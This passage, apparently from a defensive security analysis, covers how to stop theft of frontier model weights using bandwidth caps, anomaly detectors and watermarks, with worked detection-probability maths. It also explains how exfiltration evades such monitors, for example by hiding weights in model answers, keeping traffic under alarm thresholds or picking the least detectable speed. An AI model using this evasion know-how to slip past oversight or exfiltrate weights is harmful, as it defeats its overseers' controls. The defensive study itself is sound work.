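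The cost of repairing a frontier model is also uncertain, but it probably wouldn't deter a state. Repairing Qwen2-1.5B took about two-thirds of a token per parameter. At that ratio, repairing a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, would cost about a thirtieth as much as the original training, or $2.6 million based on RAND's $78 million figure for GPT-4. If the repair instead needs the same share of the training text as Qwen2's did, it would cost about $11,000.

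Having the right training text may matter more than money for restoring a compressed model. When Kim tuned an early 2-bit model only on records of programming work, it scored 77.3% on the mathematics competition. Adding general material to the tuning data raised the score to 86.0%. A thief without the company's private training data might restore a model's general knowledge but not all of its rarer skills.

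### How much tighter the cap has to be

In the Redwood Research proposal, Greenblatt expected compression to shrink the weights by "some constant factor". The cap must be lowered by the same factor to keep exfiltration equally slow. The table applies several such factors to the 3.6 TB model.

| Bits per weight | Effective size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Cap that restores 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 TB | 80 hours | 100 Mbit/s |
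| 4 | 900 GB | 20 hours | 25 Mbit/s |
| 1 | 225 GB | 5 hours | 6.3 Mbit/s |
| 0.5 | 113 GB | 2.5 hours | 3.1 Mbit/s |
| 0.1 | 22.5 GB | 30 minutes | 0.6 Mbit/s |

Compression to 4 bits per weight is routine, and a cautious company should plan for 1 bit. Brown and colleagues use 0.5 bits, a 32-fold compression, when they estimate how long a theft takes and how likely it is to succeed, but they call this level extreme. Compression to 0.1 bits is speculative.

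A service that sends 100 million users 3 TB of text a day can't lower its cap this far, because it sends 225 GB in less than two hours. Compressing the answers would allow a lower cap, but to offset the thief's compression of the weights, the service would have to shrink its answers by the same factor. A thief who hides the weights in text at 5 bits per word would still need 360 billion words for the 225 GB file.

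With 10,000 users and a cap of 0.3 GB a day, a thief would need about two years to move 225 GB and about one year to move 113 GB.

### Three defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a company could alter the weights themselves to make theft harder or easier to trace.

They first tried to make a model resist compression. Compression exploits patterns, so they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with a penalty for correlations between the rows of its weight tables. The weights became 3 to 10% harder to compress, though the results were noisy and the gains were most consistent at low bit counts. For the 3.6 TB model, this would raise the compressed size from 225 GB to at most 248 GB and add no more than half an hour to a 5-hour theft.

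Another defence regularly changes the form of the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose a model uses only the product of two numbers, 6 and 4. The company can replace them with 12 and 2 because the product is still 24. A thief who copied the 6 yesterday and the 2 today would get 12 instead. Real models allow similar changes to whole tables of weights, and Greenblatt suggested in the Redwood Research proposal that the weights be shuffled regularly so that a thief couldn't easily copy the model piece by piece.

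Brown and colleagues found that an attacker can convert the pieces back to a common form. In a test on one layer, a few dozen training steps made the recovered weights useful again. Relearning the entire model at once was much harder, and they didn't demonstrate a complete recovery. They still concluded that the defence is not enough on its own. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion less accurate, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 6%, and a skilled attacker could filter out the noise.

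Brown and colleagues preferred a forensic watermark to the other defences. It is a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the company loaded that copy. If the model turns up elsewhere, the owner can read the mark, work out which server leaked it and take legal action. The mark holds 128 bits and takes a tenth of a second to compute on one processor. Brown and colleagues could still read it without error after training the marked model on a further 1.2 million tokens.

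That is a mild test compared with what a thief would do to the weights. Repairing Qwen2-1.5B after compression took about 800 times as much text, and the compression could also erase faint patterns. Brown and colleagues report no test of the watermark after compression, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. To read the mark, the owner also needs access to the stolen weights, which a government running the model in secret would not provide. Even a watermark that survives can only help trace a theft after it has happened.

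## How learned detectors flag unusual traffic, and how often they err

A learned anomaly detector can raise an alarm while stolen weights are still leaving the network, whereas a watermark helps only after the thief has them. The detector compares current traffic with past traffic, so unlike a bandwidth cap, its success depends on how regular the traffic normally is.

### From packets to an alarm

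Most network detectors follow roughly the same steps:

1. Equipment on the network groups packets into flows. A flow is one exchange between two machines, such as a customer's question and the server's answer.
2. The detector describes each flow with a list of numbers, called features. Typical features are the bytes sent out, the duration, the destination, the time of day and the gaps between packets. The detector can measure all of these without reading the content, so it also works on encrypted traffic.
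3. It fits a statistical model, the baseline, to days or weeks of past traffic that the company believes was harmless.
4. It scores each new flow by how badly the flow fits the baseline.
5. If the score is above a threshold, it raises an alarm.
6. An analyst investigates, then dismisses the alarm, cuts the connection or takes the server offline.

The company can also let the detector cut connections automatically. This saves time, but every false alarm then interrupts somebody's work. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more thefts but also causes more false alarms, so the company has to decide how many missed thefts and false alarms it will accept.

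### An autoencoder, worked through

One common kind of baseline is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. Its middle layer is too narrow to hold all the input numbers, so the network has to learn how the features normally go together and use that to fill in the rest. When a flow breaks the usual pattern, the network reproduces it badly.

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, built a detector from small autoencoders that was light enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. They score a flow by its root mean squared error. If the flow has *n* features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the network reproduces them as *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then:

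error = √[((*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²) ÷ *n*]

Suppose a detector on an inference server uses three features, each scaled from 0 to 1: bytes sent, number of packets and duration. A longer answer takes more bytes, packets and time, so in normal traffic the three rise and fall together. A simple autoencoder could compress them into one number, the length of the answer, and reproduce all three from it.

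| Flow | Bytes, packets, duration | Reproduced as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary answer | 0.30, 0.32, 0.28 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.016 |
| A file sent at full speed | 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.38 |
| An answer with stolen data hidden in it | 0.30, 0.31, 0.29 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.008 |

Mirsky and colleagues describe setting the threshold by multiplying the largest error seen in training by a sensitivity factor of at least 1. If the largest training error was 0.05 and the factor is 2, the detector raises an alarm at 0.10. It catches the file transfer, which moved far too much data in too short a time, but misses the hidden data because that flow has the same traffic pattern as any other answer.

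A detector that looks at flows one at a time can miss a machine that sends many small messages, each of which looks normal. *Kitsune* keeps running statistics on recent traffic, giving older packets gradually less weight, so such a machine can stand out.

An autoencoder's error gives the analyst little information about what went wrong. In *IDSForge*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder that produces readable rules. Given an encrypted web connection that sent 14 packets averaging 512 bytes, it might produce a rule that flows of 9 to 22 packets averaging 430 to 610 bytes are normal. A flow that fits none of the rules triggers an alarm, and the analyst can see which conditions it broke.

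### Learning from normal traffic or from known attacks

The main alternative to an anomaly detector is a classifier, which learns to distinguish harmless from malicious traffic by training on flows that people have labelled. It can be very accurate when later attacks resemble the ones it trained on. An anomaly detector flags traffic only for being unusual, so it can also flag harmless activity, such as a surge in traffic after a successful product launch.

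Classifiers handle new attacks poorly. Mirsky and colleagues argued that labelling is slow and expensive, normal traffic differs between networks, and nobody can collect every possible attack in advance. Results from Fu and colleagues support this. They used CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of recorded traffic and attacks, and measured F1, a score that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real. Their detector scored 97.55% on a week of attacks after training on one day of harmless traffic, while the two best classifiers in the comparison scored 78.57% and 63.29% after training on two days of traffic.

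Examples of model weight theft are extremely scarce. RAND could identify only one definite leak of a leading model, so a company would have to stage its own thefts to train a classifier and hope that a real thief worked in a similar way. Training on normal traffic avoids this problem, but the company still needs staged thefts to test the detector.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector that finds 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless connections sounds excellent. Suppose it watches a network with 10 million connections a day, of which 10 are malicious:

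true alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day

false alarms: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 a day

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts to get through each day's alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

When attacks are rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless traffic can produce far more alarms than the attacks do. This is called the base-rate problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated the effect for a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, and counted every ten records as one event, for a total of 100,000 events a day. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive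 rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real.

The anomaly detectors for which Axelsson could find results had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Those systems are very old now, but the same arithmetic still applies. Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records and the number of intrusions would probably not grow as fast.

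Even a small number of alarms can be a problem if nearly all are false. Axelsson cited research on control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. He thought a security officer would learn to ignore such a detector even with enough time to check every alarm. When he wrote, no one had tested this experimentally in computer security.

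### Counting by server or by day

The 10,000 false alarms arise partly because the detector scores every connection separately. Suppose the 10 million connections are spread evenly over 1,000 servers, and all 10 malicious ones come from the same server. The company could group the alarms by server and investigate only those servers with many alarms.

Each healthy server would have about 10 false alarms a day, and the compromised one would have about 20 alarms. If the analysts investigate only servers with at least 20 alarms, they will investigate three or four healthy servers a day by chance. That is far less work than 10,000 separate checks, but they will miss the compromised server almost half the time. These estimates also assume that false alarms occur independently, when in practice one odd but harmless job could set off hundreds on the same machine.

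Alternatively, the detector could score each server once a day on its combined traffic. With the same error rates, it would raise one false alarm a day and have a 99% chance of catching the compromised server, so about half of the alarms would be real. But it might miss the compromised server more often, because ten bad connections among 10,000 may hardly change the server's daily totals.

Learned detectors are better suited to catching bulk theft, because it can't be done in ten small connections. If a thief compresses a 3.6 TB model to 225 GB and each answer carries a page of about 3 kilobytes, the theft takes 75 million answers even without disguising the data. Axelsson made a similar point about intruders who use a stolen identity. They may leave many more traces than the ten records he assumed, so his calculation may underestimate detectors that look for those traces.

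In the example with 10 million connections, if a theft used 1% of them and the detector still recognised 99% of those, it would raise 99,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, which would be hard to overlook. But the detector may not recognise the thief's connections at all if the data is hidden in the model's answers.

Thefts of weights are also much rarer than one a day. If there were one attempt a year, the detector that scores 1,000 servers daily would raise about 365 false alarms for one true alarm. An analyst can easily investigate one alarm a day, but may become less careful after a year without a real theft.

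The company can reduce false alarms further by waiting until a server looks odd two days in a row. This would leave about one false alarm every three years if false alarms on different days were independent, but many wouldn't be, because a server with a new and legitimate job looks odd on both days. Waiting also gives the thief another day, and at 100 Mbit/s the 225 GB file takes five hours to send.

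### What recent tests found

Two recent studies tested detectors on data theft itself. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) looked at data hidden in DNS lookups, the small queries computers send to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Almost every network allows these queries, and encrypting them hides their content from the defender. The test sent out an image file in six patterns, including a slow one and one designed for stealth. The table gives results for two of the four detectors, both classifiers. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other is logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features.

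| Transfer pattern | Flows produced | Found by random forest | Found by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big burst | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Burst | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High speed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Classic | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Low speed | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Stealth | 255 | 253 | 18 |

Sending the file slowly did not help the thief much here, because it spread the file over more flows and gave the detector more chances to flag one. A defender may need only one correct alarm to find the compromised machine, and even logistic regression, which missed 93% of the stealthy flows, caught 18 of them.

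But the test used only one file, an image that is tiny compared with model weights. Three of the patterns produced a single flow each, so 100% can mean one success out of one. Readers also can't judge the results without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flagged everything would find every theft.

*Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) studied data theft over I2P, a network that passes encrypted traffic through volunteers' computers to hide who is communicating with whom. A first classifier separated I2P traffic from other traffic with 99.96% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.006%. A second classifier, designed to distinguish theft from legitimate use within the I2P traffic, detected 92.85% of the theft flows.

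The study calls the second classifier's false-positive rate manageable, but that depends on how rare theft is. If one I2P flow in a thousand were theft, a 1% rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every true one. The first classifier's rate is far lower, at 0.006%, but it would still produce 600 false alarms a day on a network with 10 million daily connections.

Fu and colleagues tested anomaly detection more broadly, though on network attacks in general rather than data theft. Their detector had an F1 score of at least 98.79% on all six public datasets, about as good as classifiers trained on labelled attacks. When they installed its rules in Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection program, and replayed recorded traffic, the scores stayed within 2.11 points of the earlier results.

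An F1 score also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. The detector in the worked example, with 99% detection and 0.1% false positives, would score 99.4% if half of the connections were attacks. The same detector would score about 0.2% on the network with 10 attacks in 10 million connections.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Security researchers have long known that detectors can do well in a laboratory and badly on a real network. Sommer and Paxson raised the problem in the 2010 paper *Outside the Closed World*. The closed world is a test environment containing only the kinds of traffic its designers thought to include.

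*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), an update of a 2022 paper, reviews 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten such faults. Every paper had at least three. In 60% of them, the data did not properly represent the real problem, and in 57% the model had trained on information it wouldn't have in practice. Nearly half tested only in a laboratory without discussing the practical limits. Fewer papers, 10%, misread their results by overlooking how rare attacks are, but a third used measures that didn't suit the task.

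*Kitsune* was also tested against a very simple detector that counted packets in ten-second windows and raised an alarm when the count was well outside the usual range. The data came from the *Kitsune* project and covered 119 minutes on a small wireless network with three PCs and nine smart devices. Malicious software began to spread on the network during that time.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the packet counter detected 99.6% of the malicious packets, and *Kitsune* detected 88.2%. Arp and colleagues concluded that the test was too easy to show whether the complicated detector was worth building, not that counting packets is a good defence. In the recording, the harmless traffic seems to stop when the attack begins, which one wouldn't expect on a real network, and the attack is far more conspicuous than a real one would be.

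The newer studies avoid some of these faults. The DNS study includes a simple method for comparison and several attempts at evasion. Fu and colleagues compare their detector with nine others and test it on days that come after its training data, which reduces the risk of future information leaking into training. But none of the three studies describes a trial on live traffic at the scale of a large AI service. They provide decent evidence that detectors can recognise known techniques for hiding theft, but very little about how many false alarms an AI company would get or how well a detector would catch someone stealing terabytes from an inference server.

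### Whether inference servers are easier to watch

Fu and colleagues fit separate rules for each server because the traffic to any one server depends on the services it offers and so stays fairly stable. The same reasoning suggests that an inference server, which does one job, should have a much clearer baseline than an office network, which carries video calls, software updates and personal browsing. If an inference server suddenly looks up strange DNS names or joins I2P, almost any detector should flag it, and a firewall rule that forbids such connections should catch it too.

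A learned detector could miss a theft because customers request anything from a single word to a long program. The traffic's destination is also a weak clue, because some customer accounts may belong to the thief. Brown and colleagues note that the thief could switch between many such accounts to imitate realistic use.

Each argument is right about a different kind of theft. Opening a new connection or sending files in an unusual format departs from the server's routine, and the variation in normal answers doesn't hide that. If a thief instead hides data in valid answers, the server's routine doesn't change, so the detector can only look for unusual amounts of traffic or odd behaviour by customers' accounts. Checking the text of the answers is a separate defence.

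Suppose the service sends an average of 3 TB of text a day, and daily totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5% of that average. An alarm set at 10% above average would go off falsely on about eight days a year. To move the 225 GB file hidden in text, the thief would have to send 360 billion words, or about 2.2 TB.

- If the thief adds 10% to the daily traffic, the transfer takes about a week. Each day has roughly a 50% chance of triggering the alarm, so the thief is very unlikely to finish without setting it off.
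- If the thief adds 2%, the transfer takes 36 days. The company should expect about two alarms in that time, compared with a little under one if nothing is wrong.

In the second case the detector may well raise an alarm, but an analyst would have little reason to treat it differently from the usual false alarms. If the thief alters answers that customers were going to receive anyway, total traffic doesn't rise. A detector that watches each server or account separately might do better, because a theft concentrated in one place is a larger share of the traffic there.

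The example also shows that a detector that relies on volume is less likely to raise a useful alarm as the thief slows down. Brown and colleagues leave out this effect by making a common simplification: they assume that the defender has the same chance of detecting the thief every day, no matter how much the thief sends. They say they chose this assumption for simplicity, and it is a reasonable starting point.

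### When normal traffic changes

A baseline is built from past traffic, but an AI service's traffic can change quickly when a new model writes longer answers or a feature becomes popular. The resulting mismatch, whether gradual or sudden, is called drift. A detector that doesn't adapt will start to flag ordinary customers, and the company will have to retrain it or raise the threshold.

Fu and colleagues update their detector when its false-positive rate, measured on traffic that analysts have checked, exceeds a target. They retrain it on the confirmed false alarms and on artificial examples of traffic it already accepts, so it keeps what it has learned without the company having to store all the old traffic. However, if an analyst mistakes a theft for a false alarm, the detector may learn a rule that accepts that kind of theft, and the error could last until somebody finds and deletes the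 rule.

If an intruder is already stealing data when the company records its baseline, the detector may learn to treat the theft as normal. The rule that sets the threshold from the largest training error is especially fragile, because a single very strange flow can raise the threshold for all later traffic. A detector that keeps learning may also gradually adjust to an intruder whose activity grows slowly. Axelsson listed this problem in 2000 among the known problems of anomaly detection.

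Companies can reduce the risk by training on traffic from several periods, keeping an old baseline for comparison, and having people review large changes. They can't assume the training data is clean just because nobody noticed a theft.

A capable thief may study the detector and stay within its limits. Arp and colleagues found that more than half of the papers they reviewed at least partly neglected attacks on the learning system. They note that a model relying on only a few features may be easier to evade. Using more features makes the thief's job harder, because they must all look normal at once, but it also gives harmless traffic more ways to look unusual.

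A detection rate from a benchmark is hard to apply to a state intelligence agency because it is an average over the attacks in the test. If a detector catches 99% of those attacks, a thief who can choose the method will look for one among the 1% it misses, and may be able to practise on a copy of the detector before attacking the real network.

### What a detector can see that a cap cannot

A detector can monitor much more than outbound traffic. Before the weights leave, a thief usually has to log in, find them, read them and perhaps compress them. With access to the right logs, a detector could flag an account that starts reading entire weight files, or a server that is using its processors for something other than answering requests. Either alert would give the company a chance to act before any weights leave, which a bandwidth cap cannot do because it only limits outbound traffic.

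Detection can also help when passwords are stolen. An intruder who uses a real employee's account has that employee's permissions, so access rules won't stop them. But they may log in at an unusual hour or open files that the employee never uses. Axelsson listed the abuse of legitimate privileges among the things that anomaly detection could find and that companies can't easily write into a fixed policy. Detection can also help against some insiders, though one whose normal job is to copy weights between servers would be hard to tell from a thief.

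Detectors can also help cover routes out of the network that the cap's designers overlooked. A cap limits only the traffic on the connection where the company installed it. If data can also leave through a maintenance connection or a misconfigured machine, a detector inside the network might flag data moving towards that exit.

A detector doesn't have to slow traffic down, because it can analyse a copy while the original goes straight through. Even a detector that sits in the path can be fast. The one built by Fu and colleagues typically added about three millionths of a second per packet and handled 7.8 Gbit/s. The main drawbacks are that detectors take up analysts' time and, if the company blocks traffic automatically, interrupt harmless work.

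A detector does not limit the loss when it misses a theft, so the thief can take the whole model and come back for the next. A bandwidth cap still limits how fast data can leave, even if nobody ever learns of the theft. Even a correct alarm may come too late, because at 10 Gbit/s the 225 GB file takes three minutes to leave, which is less time than an analyst needs to check one alarm in the worked example.

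## How a cap lengthens the time available for detection

If three minutes is too short to check an alarm, the company can check alarms faster or slow the theft down with an egress cap. The detection window is the time between the start of an outbound theft and its completion, when the defender can still stop it. If the thief has to move *S* bits (the model's effective size) and the cap allows *r* bits per second, the window lasts at least *S* ÷ *r* seconds.

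### Setting the cap

Two things have to happen within the window. A person or a program has to recognise the theft, which takes a time *D* from the moment the first stolen bits leave. The company then needs a further time *R* to check the alarm, find the machines involved, agree to interrupt a paying service and cut the connection. The theft fails if:

*S* ÷ *r* > *D* + *R*

The cap therefore has to satisfy:

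*r* < *S* ÷ (*D* + *R*)

Suppose the company needs 10 days in all, or 864,000 seconds. For the uncompressed 3.6 TB model, the cap has to be below:

2.88 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 864,000 seconds = 33 Mbit/s

If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold to 225 GB, the limit falls to about 2 Mbit/s.

A cap just under the limit stops the theft only when the thief already has nearly all of the file. That is enough if part of a model is worth far less than the whole, as Brown and colleagues assume. To lose no more than a tenth of the file, a company has to set the cap ten times lower.

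The text service with 100 million users sends 278 Mbit/s on average, so it can't choose its cap this way. It has to start from a cap that can carry its traffic and work out how fast its staff must react. With a cap at twice its average traffic, 556 Mbit/s, the 225 GB file takes 54 minutes to leave, which is how long the company has to detect the theft and respond. A model with 10,000 selected users sends only 0.3 GB a day, so a cap at twice that rate gives the company 375 days.

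### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures dwell time, the time between a break-in and its discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Companies that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, while those alerted by an outsider took a median of 25, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

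Ten days therefore looks like a fair guess for how long a typical intruder goes unnoticed, but someone stealing model weights may take longer to detect. TechTarget's *News brief* gives a median of 416 days for about 15 years ago and attributes the fall partly to attacks such as ransomware, which companies discover quickly because the attackers demand money. A spy stealing weights would make no such demand. Kutscher reports a median of 122 days for espionage, and intruders using one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

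The table shows the highest cap that would work for each of these times, if they covered both detection and response.

| Time to detect and respond | Highest cap for 3.6 TB | Highest cap for 225 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 Gbit/s | 500 Mbit/s |
| 1 day | 333 Mbit/s | 21 Mbit/s |
| 10 days | 33 Mbit/s | 2.1 Mbit/s |
| 14 days (median, all intrusions) | 24 Mbit/s | 1.5 Mbit/s |
| 122 days (median, espionage) | 2.7 Mbit/s | 170 kbit/s |
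| 400 days (BRICKSTORM) | 830 kbit/s | 52 kbit/s |

A cap based on the median dwell time would let many thefts finish, because half of the intruders stay hidden for longer. Mandiant's figures also leave out intruders who were never found. On the other hand, dwell time starts at the break-in, and a thief may need weeks to reach the weights before sending anything. The figures also come from companies in many industries, whereas a data centre with a detector trained on its outbound traffic might notice an unusual transfer within minutes.

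Detecting an intruder after the data has gone is too late to prevent the theft. ITPro's *‘Every hour ransomware goes undetected drastically increases its potential blast radius’* describes a survey by the security firm ExtraHop in which nearly half of the organisations noticed an intrusion only after they had lost data. Of those surveyed, 14% learned of the attack from the attackers. ExtraHop sells detection products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but its survey shows why the time available for detection matters as well as the quality of the detector.

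### The odds of finishing a theft

The cap-setting rule treats detection as if it came after a fixed number of days, when really it is a matter of chance. Brown and colleagues model the chance directly, for a thief who hides the weights in a model's answers to fake accounts. They first calculate how many days the theft takes:

*T* = *M* × *c* ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*)

- *M* is the size of the uncompressed model, 2.88 × 10¹³ bits.
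- *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression. It is 1 for an uncompressed model and 1/32 for one compressed 32-fold.
- *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, 240,000 for ten pages of text.
- *N* is the number of accounts the thief uses each day. They set it at 200,000, or 0.2% of 100 million users.
- *s* is the share of output bits that can carry hidden data. A word takes up about 40 bits and can hide 5, which they round to 0.1.

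With these figures, the thief receives 4.8 × 10⁹ hidden bits a day, or 600 MB. Stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. Compressing it 32-fold reduces the time to 187.5 days.

If the company has a chance *p* of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief has to get through *T* days in a row without being noticed:

chance of success = (1 − *p*)ᵀ

Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1%. They call this value highly situational and assume attackers would adjust their activity to keep it fairly low. The table's second column is for a company ten times better at detection.

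| What users receive | Compression | Days to finish | Success if *p* = 0.1% | Success if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none | 6,000 | 0.2% | almost zero |
| Text | 32-fold | 187.5 | 83% | 15% |
| Text and one image | none | 118 | 89% | 31% |
| Text and one image | 32-fold | 3.7 | 99.6% | 96% |

When *p* is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on *p* × *T*, so the benefits of slowing the thief and of watching more closely multiply. For the 187.5-day theft, raising *p* tenfold cuts the chance of success from 83% to 15%, and so does making the theft take ten times as long with *p* left at 0.1%. Doing both reduces it to about one in 150 million. That last figure is not a realistic estimate, because it assumes that nothing changes for five years, but two modest improvements together can achieve more than either alone.

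For the image service with compression, even the better detector hardly helps, because the theft takes only 3.7 days and the chance of detecting it is 1% a day. The company would have to raise *p* to about 17% a day to stop half of such thefts.

A 0.1% daily chance of discovery may be too pessimistic, since it implies that half of all thieves would stay unnoticed for almost two years. If the chance were the same every day, Mandiant's 122-day median time to discovery for espionage would correspond to a daily chance of about 0.57%. At that rate, the 187.5-day theft would succeed 34% of the time instead of 83%. But the true rate for the best intruders could be lower, because Mandiant can count only intruders who were found.

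The formula also holds only if the theft stops as soon as anyone notices it. If the company needs *R* days to respond, detection is useful only in the first *T* − *R* days, and the thief's chance of success becomes (1 − *p*) raised to the power *T* − *R*. A two-day response time makes little difference when the theft lasts six months, but it is more than half the length of the 3.7-day theft.

This model has no separate variable for the cap. Brown and colleagues assume that the company has already matched its bandwidth to what its users need, which limits *E*. The thief's accounts receive only 6 GB of text a day out of the service's 3 TB, so lowering a cap from twice the average traffic to 1.5 times wouldn't slow the theft. The cap mainly prevents the thief from simply sending the file at full speed.

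A cap can also raise *p* indirectly. To set one, a company has to find out what normally leaves its network and why. Anthropic reports that this work has improved its detection and response.

### Does going slower help the thief hide?

Brown and colleagues list the fixed *p* among the limitations of their model. If a thief who sends less is also harder to notice, a longer window could help less, or not at all.

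A small extension of their formula can show when this happens. It is an original derivation, not a published result, and the numbers in the example below are only illustrative. Suppose the company detects the thief at a rate per day of:

*h*₀ + *kr*

Here *r* is the number of bits the thief sends per day. The first term, *h*₀, is the rate of detection from staying inside the network, for example because an engineer might find the thief's software or an outside agency might warn the company. The second term grows with the traffic, and *k* is the extra risk of detection for each bit sent.

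Over a very short time *dt*, the chance of staying unnoticed is 1 − (*h*₀ + *kr*)*dt*. Multiplying these chances together over *T* days gives exp(−(*h*₀ + *kr*)*T*), where exp means the number 2.718… raised to the power in brackets. Sending *S* bits takes *S* ÷ *r* days, so:

chance of success = exp(−(*h*₀*S* ÷ *r* + *kS*))

The speed *r* appears only in the first term. Slowing the thief therefore increases the risk of detection from staying inside, but not from the traffic itself, because the thief still has to send the same *S* bits.

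Random checks on the model's answers pose the second kind of risk. To move 225 GB at 5 hidden bits per word, a thief needs about 720 million pages of text. If the company inspects one page in a million, it will see about 720 of the thief's pages whether the theft lasts a month or ten years. The same applies if customers spot altered answers. Greenblatt argued in the Redwood Research proposal that users would notice strange or low-quality text, which would limit how much an attacker could hide in it.

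In the next table, *h*₀ is 0.57% a day, in line with the espionage median, and *k* is set so that sending the whole file carries a 39% risk of detection at any speed. The last three columns give the chance that the theft succeeds when the company can detect only the thief's presence, only the outbound traffic, or both.

| Speed | Time to send 225 GB | Presence only | Traffic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
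| 100 Mbit/s | 5 hours | 99.9% | 61% | 61% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 21 days | 89% | 61% | 54% |
| 100 kbit/s | 208 days | 31% | 61% | 19% |
| 10 kbit/s | 5.7 years | under 0.001% | 61% | under 0.001% |

If *h*₀ were zero, a cap would delay the theft without changing the odds of detection. A company that relies on a cap should therefore also search its own servers for intruders, since this raises *h*₀ and so increases the chance of detecting the thief on each extra day the theft takes.

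But many detectors don't fit the straight-line assumption. An alarm that goes off when traffic is 10% above average may miss a thief who adds 2%, so five times the speed can bring much more than five times the risk. In that case, slowing down does help the thief, up to a point.

Suppose the traffic risk grows with the square of the speed, and at 1 Mbit/s it equals the 0.57% daily risk from staying inside. The thief's best speed is then 1 Mbit/s, with a 79% chance of success. Going ten times faster or ten times slower cuts that chance to 30%, because the faster traffic is too conspicuous and the slower theft takes too long. A 10 Mbit/s cap makes no difference to a thief who knows this, but a 100 kbit/s cap forces them below their best speed.

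A cap affects the odds of detection only if it is lower than the speed the thief would have chosen without it. The company doesn't know that speed, which is a reason to set the cap as low as legitimate traffic allows. The cap is still useful if the thief is wrong about the detector or if the detector is broken.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg and colleagues divide thefts into three regimes according to how long they take:

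- **Fast:** the weights are gone before people can intervene.
- **Intermediate:** the theft takes days or weeks, so an incident-response team has time to find and stop it.
- **Slow:** the theft takes months or years, and the model may no longer be valuable when the thief finally has all of it.

Ordinary data theft is often fast. According to a report by the security company ReliaQuest, cited by TechTarget, the time taken to steal data fell from four hours in 2024 to six minutes in 2025. Those thefts probably involved much smaller files, but a 5 Gbit/s connection can also transfer 225 GB in six minutes.

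In the discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg says the cap should move a theft from the fast regime to the intermediate one, and monitoring and response should then move it to the slow one.

Monitoring can slow a theft even if it never catches the thief. Rinberg and colleagues explain that any detection scheme forces the thief either to risk discovery or to send data too slowly for the scheme to detect. If that undetectable rate is low enough, a careful thief needs years. They estimate that their own method, which re-runs a sample of the model's answers, would slow an undetected theft about 200-fold, so a theft that would have taken two days would take more than a year.

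The defence needs both the cap and the detector. If the theft is too fast, the detector has no time to help, which is why the post compares the cap to a backstop. If there is a cap but no detector, the thief has no reason to go slower than the cap allows. For a popular text service, the cap barely slows theft enough for the detector to help, because a compressed model can still be stolen in 54 minutes.

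Where the slow regime begins depends on who the thief is. Rinberg gives two years as an example. For the 225 GB file to take that long to steal, the company would have to limit the thief to about 29 kbit/s. A competitor might have little use for a two-year-old model. But for hacking or weapons research, the model would be as useful as when it was new, unless the world's defences had improved in the meantime.

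### Three thefts, with and without each defence

Suppose a company runs a text service with 100 million users, 10,000 inference servers and a 10 Gbit/s internet connection. The service sends 3 TB a day, and a thief has compressed the company's model to 225 GB. The company can install a 556 Mbit/s cap at the chokepoint, a detector that raises an alarm within five minutes of clearly abnormal traffic, or both. After an alarm, staff need another 30 minutes to cut the connection.

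| Theft | Cap alone | Detector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast copy from one server | Finishes in 54 minutes | Finishes in 3 minutes, before the alarm | Company stops it after 35 minutes |
| Slow leak hidden in answers | Finishes in 375 days | 12% to 69% chance of finishing | Same odds, but no final dash |
| 10,000 servers at once | Finishes in 54 minutes | Finishes in 3 minutes | Company stops it after 35 minutes if the detector watches total traffic |

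In the fast copy, one compromised server sends the file undisguised and as quickly as it can. With the cap alone, the copy takes 54 minutes if the thief uses the whole allowance, or 108 minutes if the thief uses only the half that customers' answers don't need.

With both defences, the company cuts the connection after 35 minutes. By then a thief using the whole allowance has taken 146 GB, or 65% of the file. This is a success only if two-thirds of a compressed model is worth little. If the system blocks suspicious traffic automatically, as Anthropic says its own can, the thief gets only the 21 GB sent in the five minutes before the alarm.

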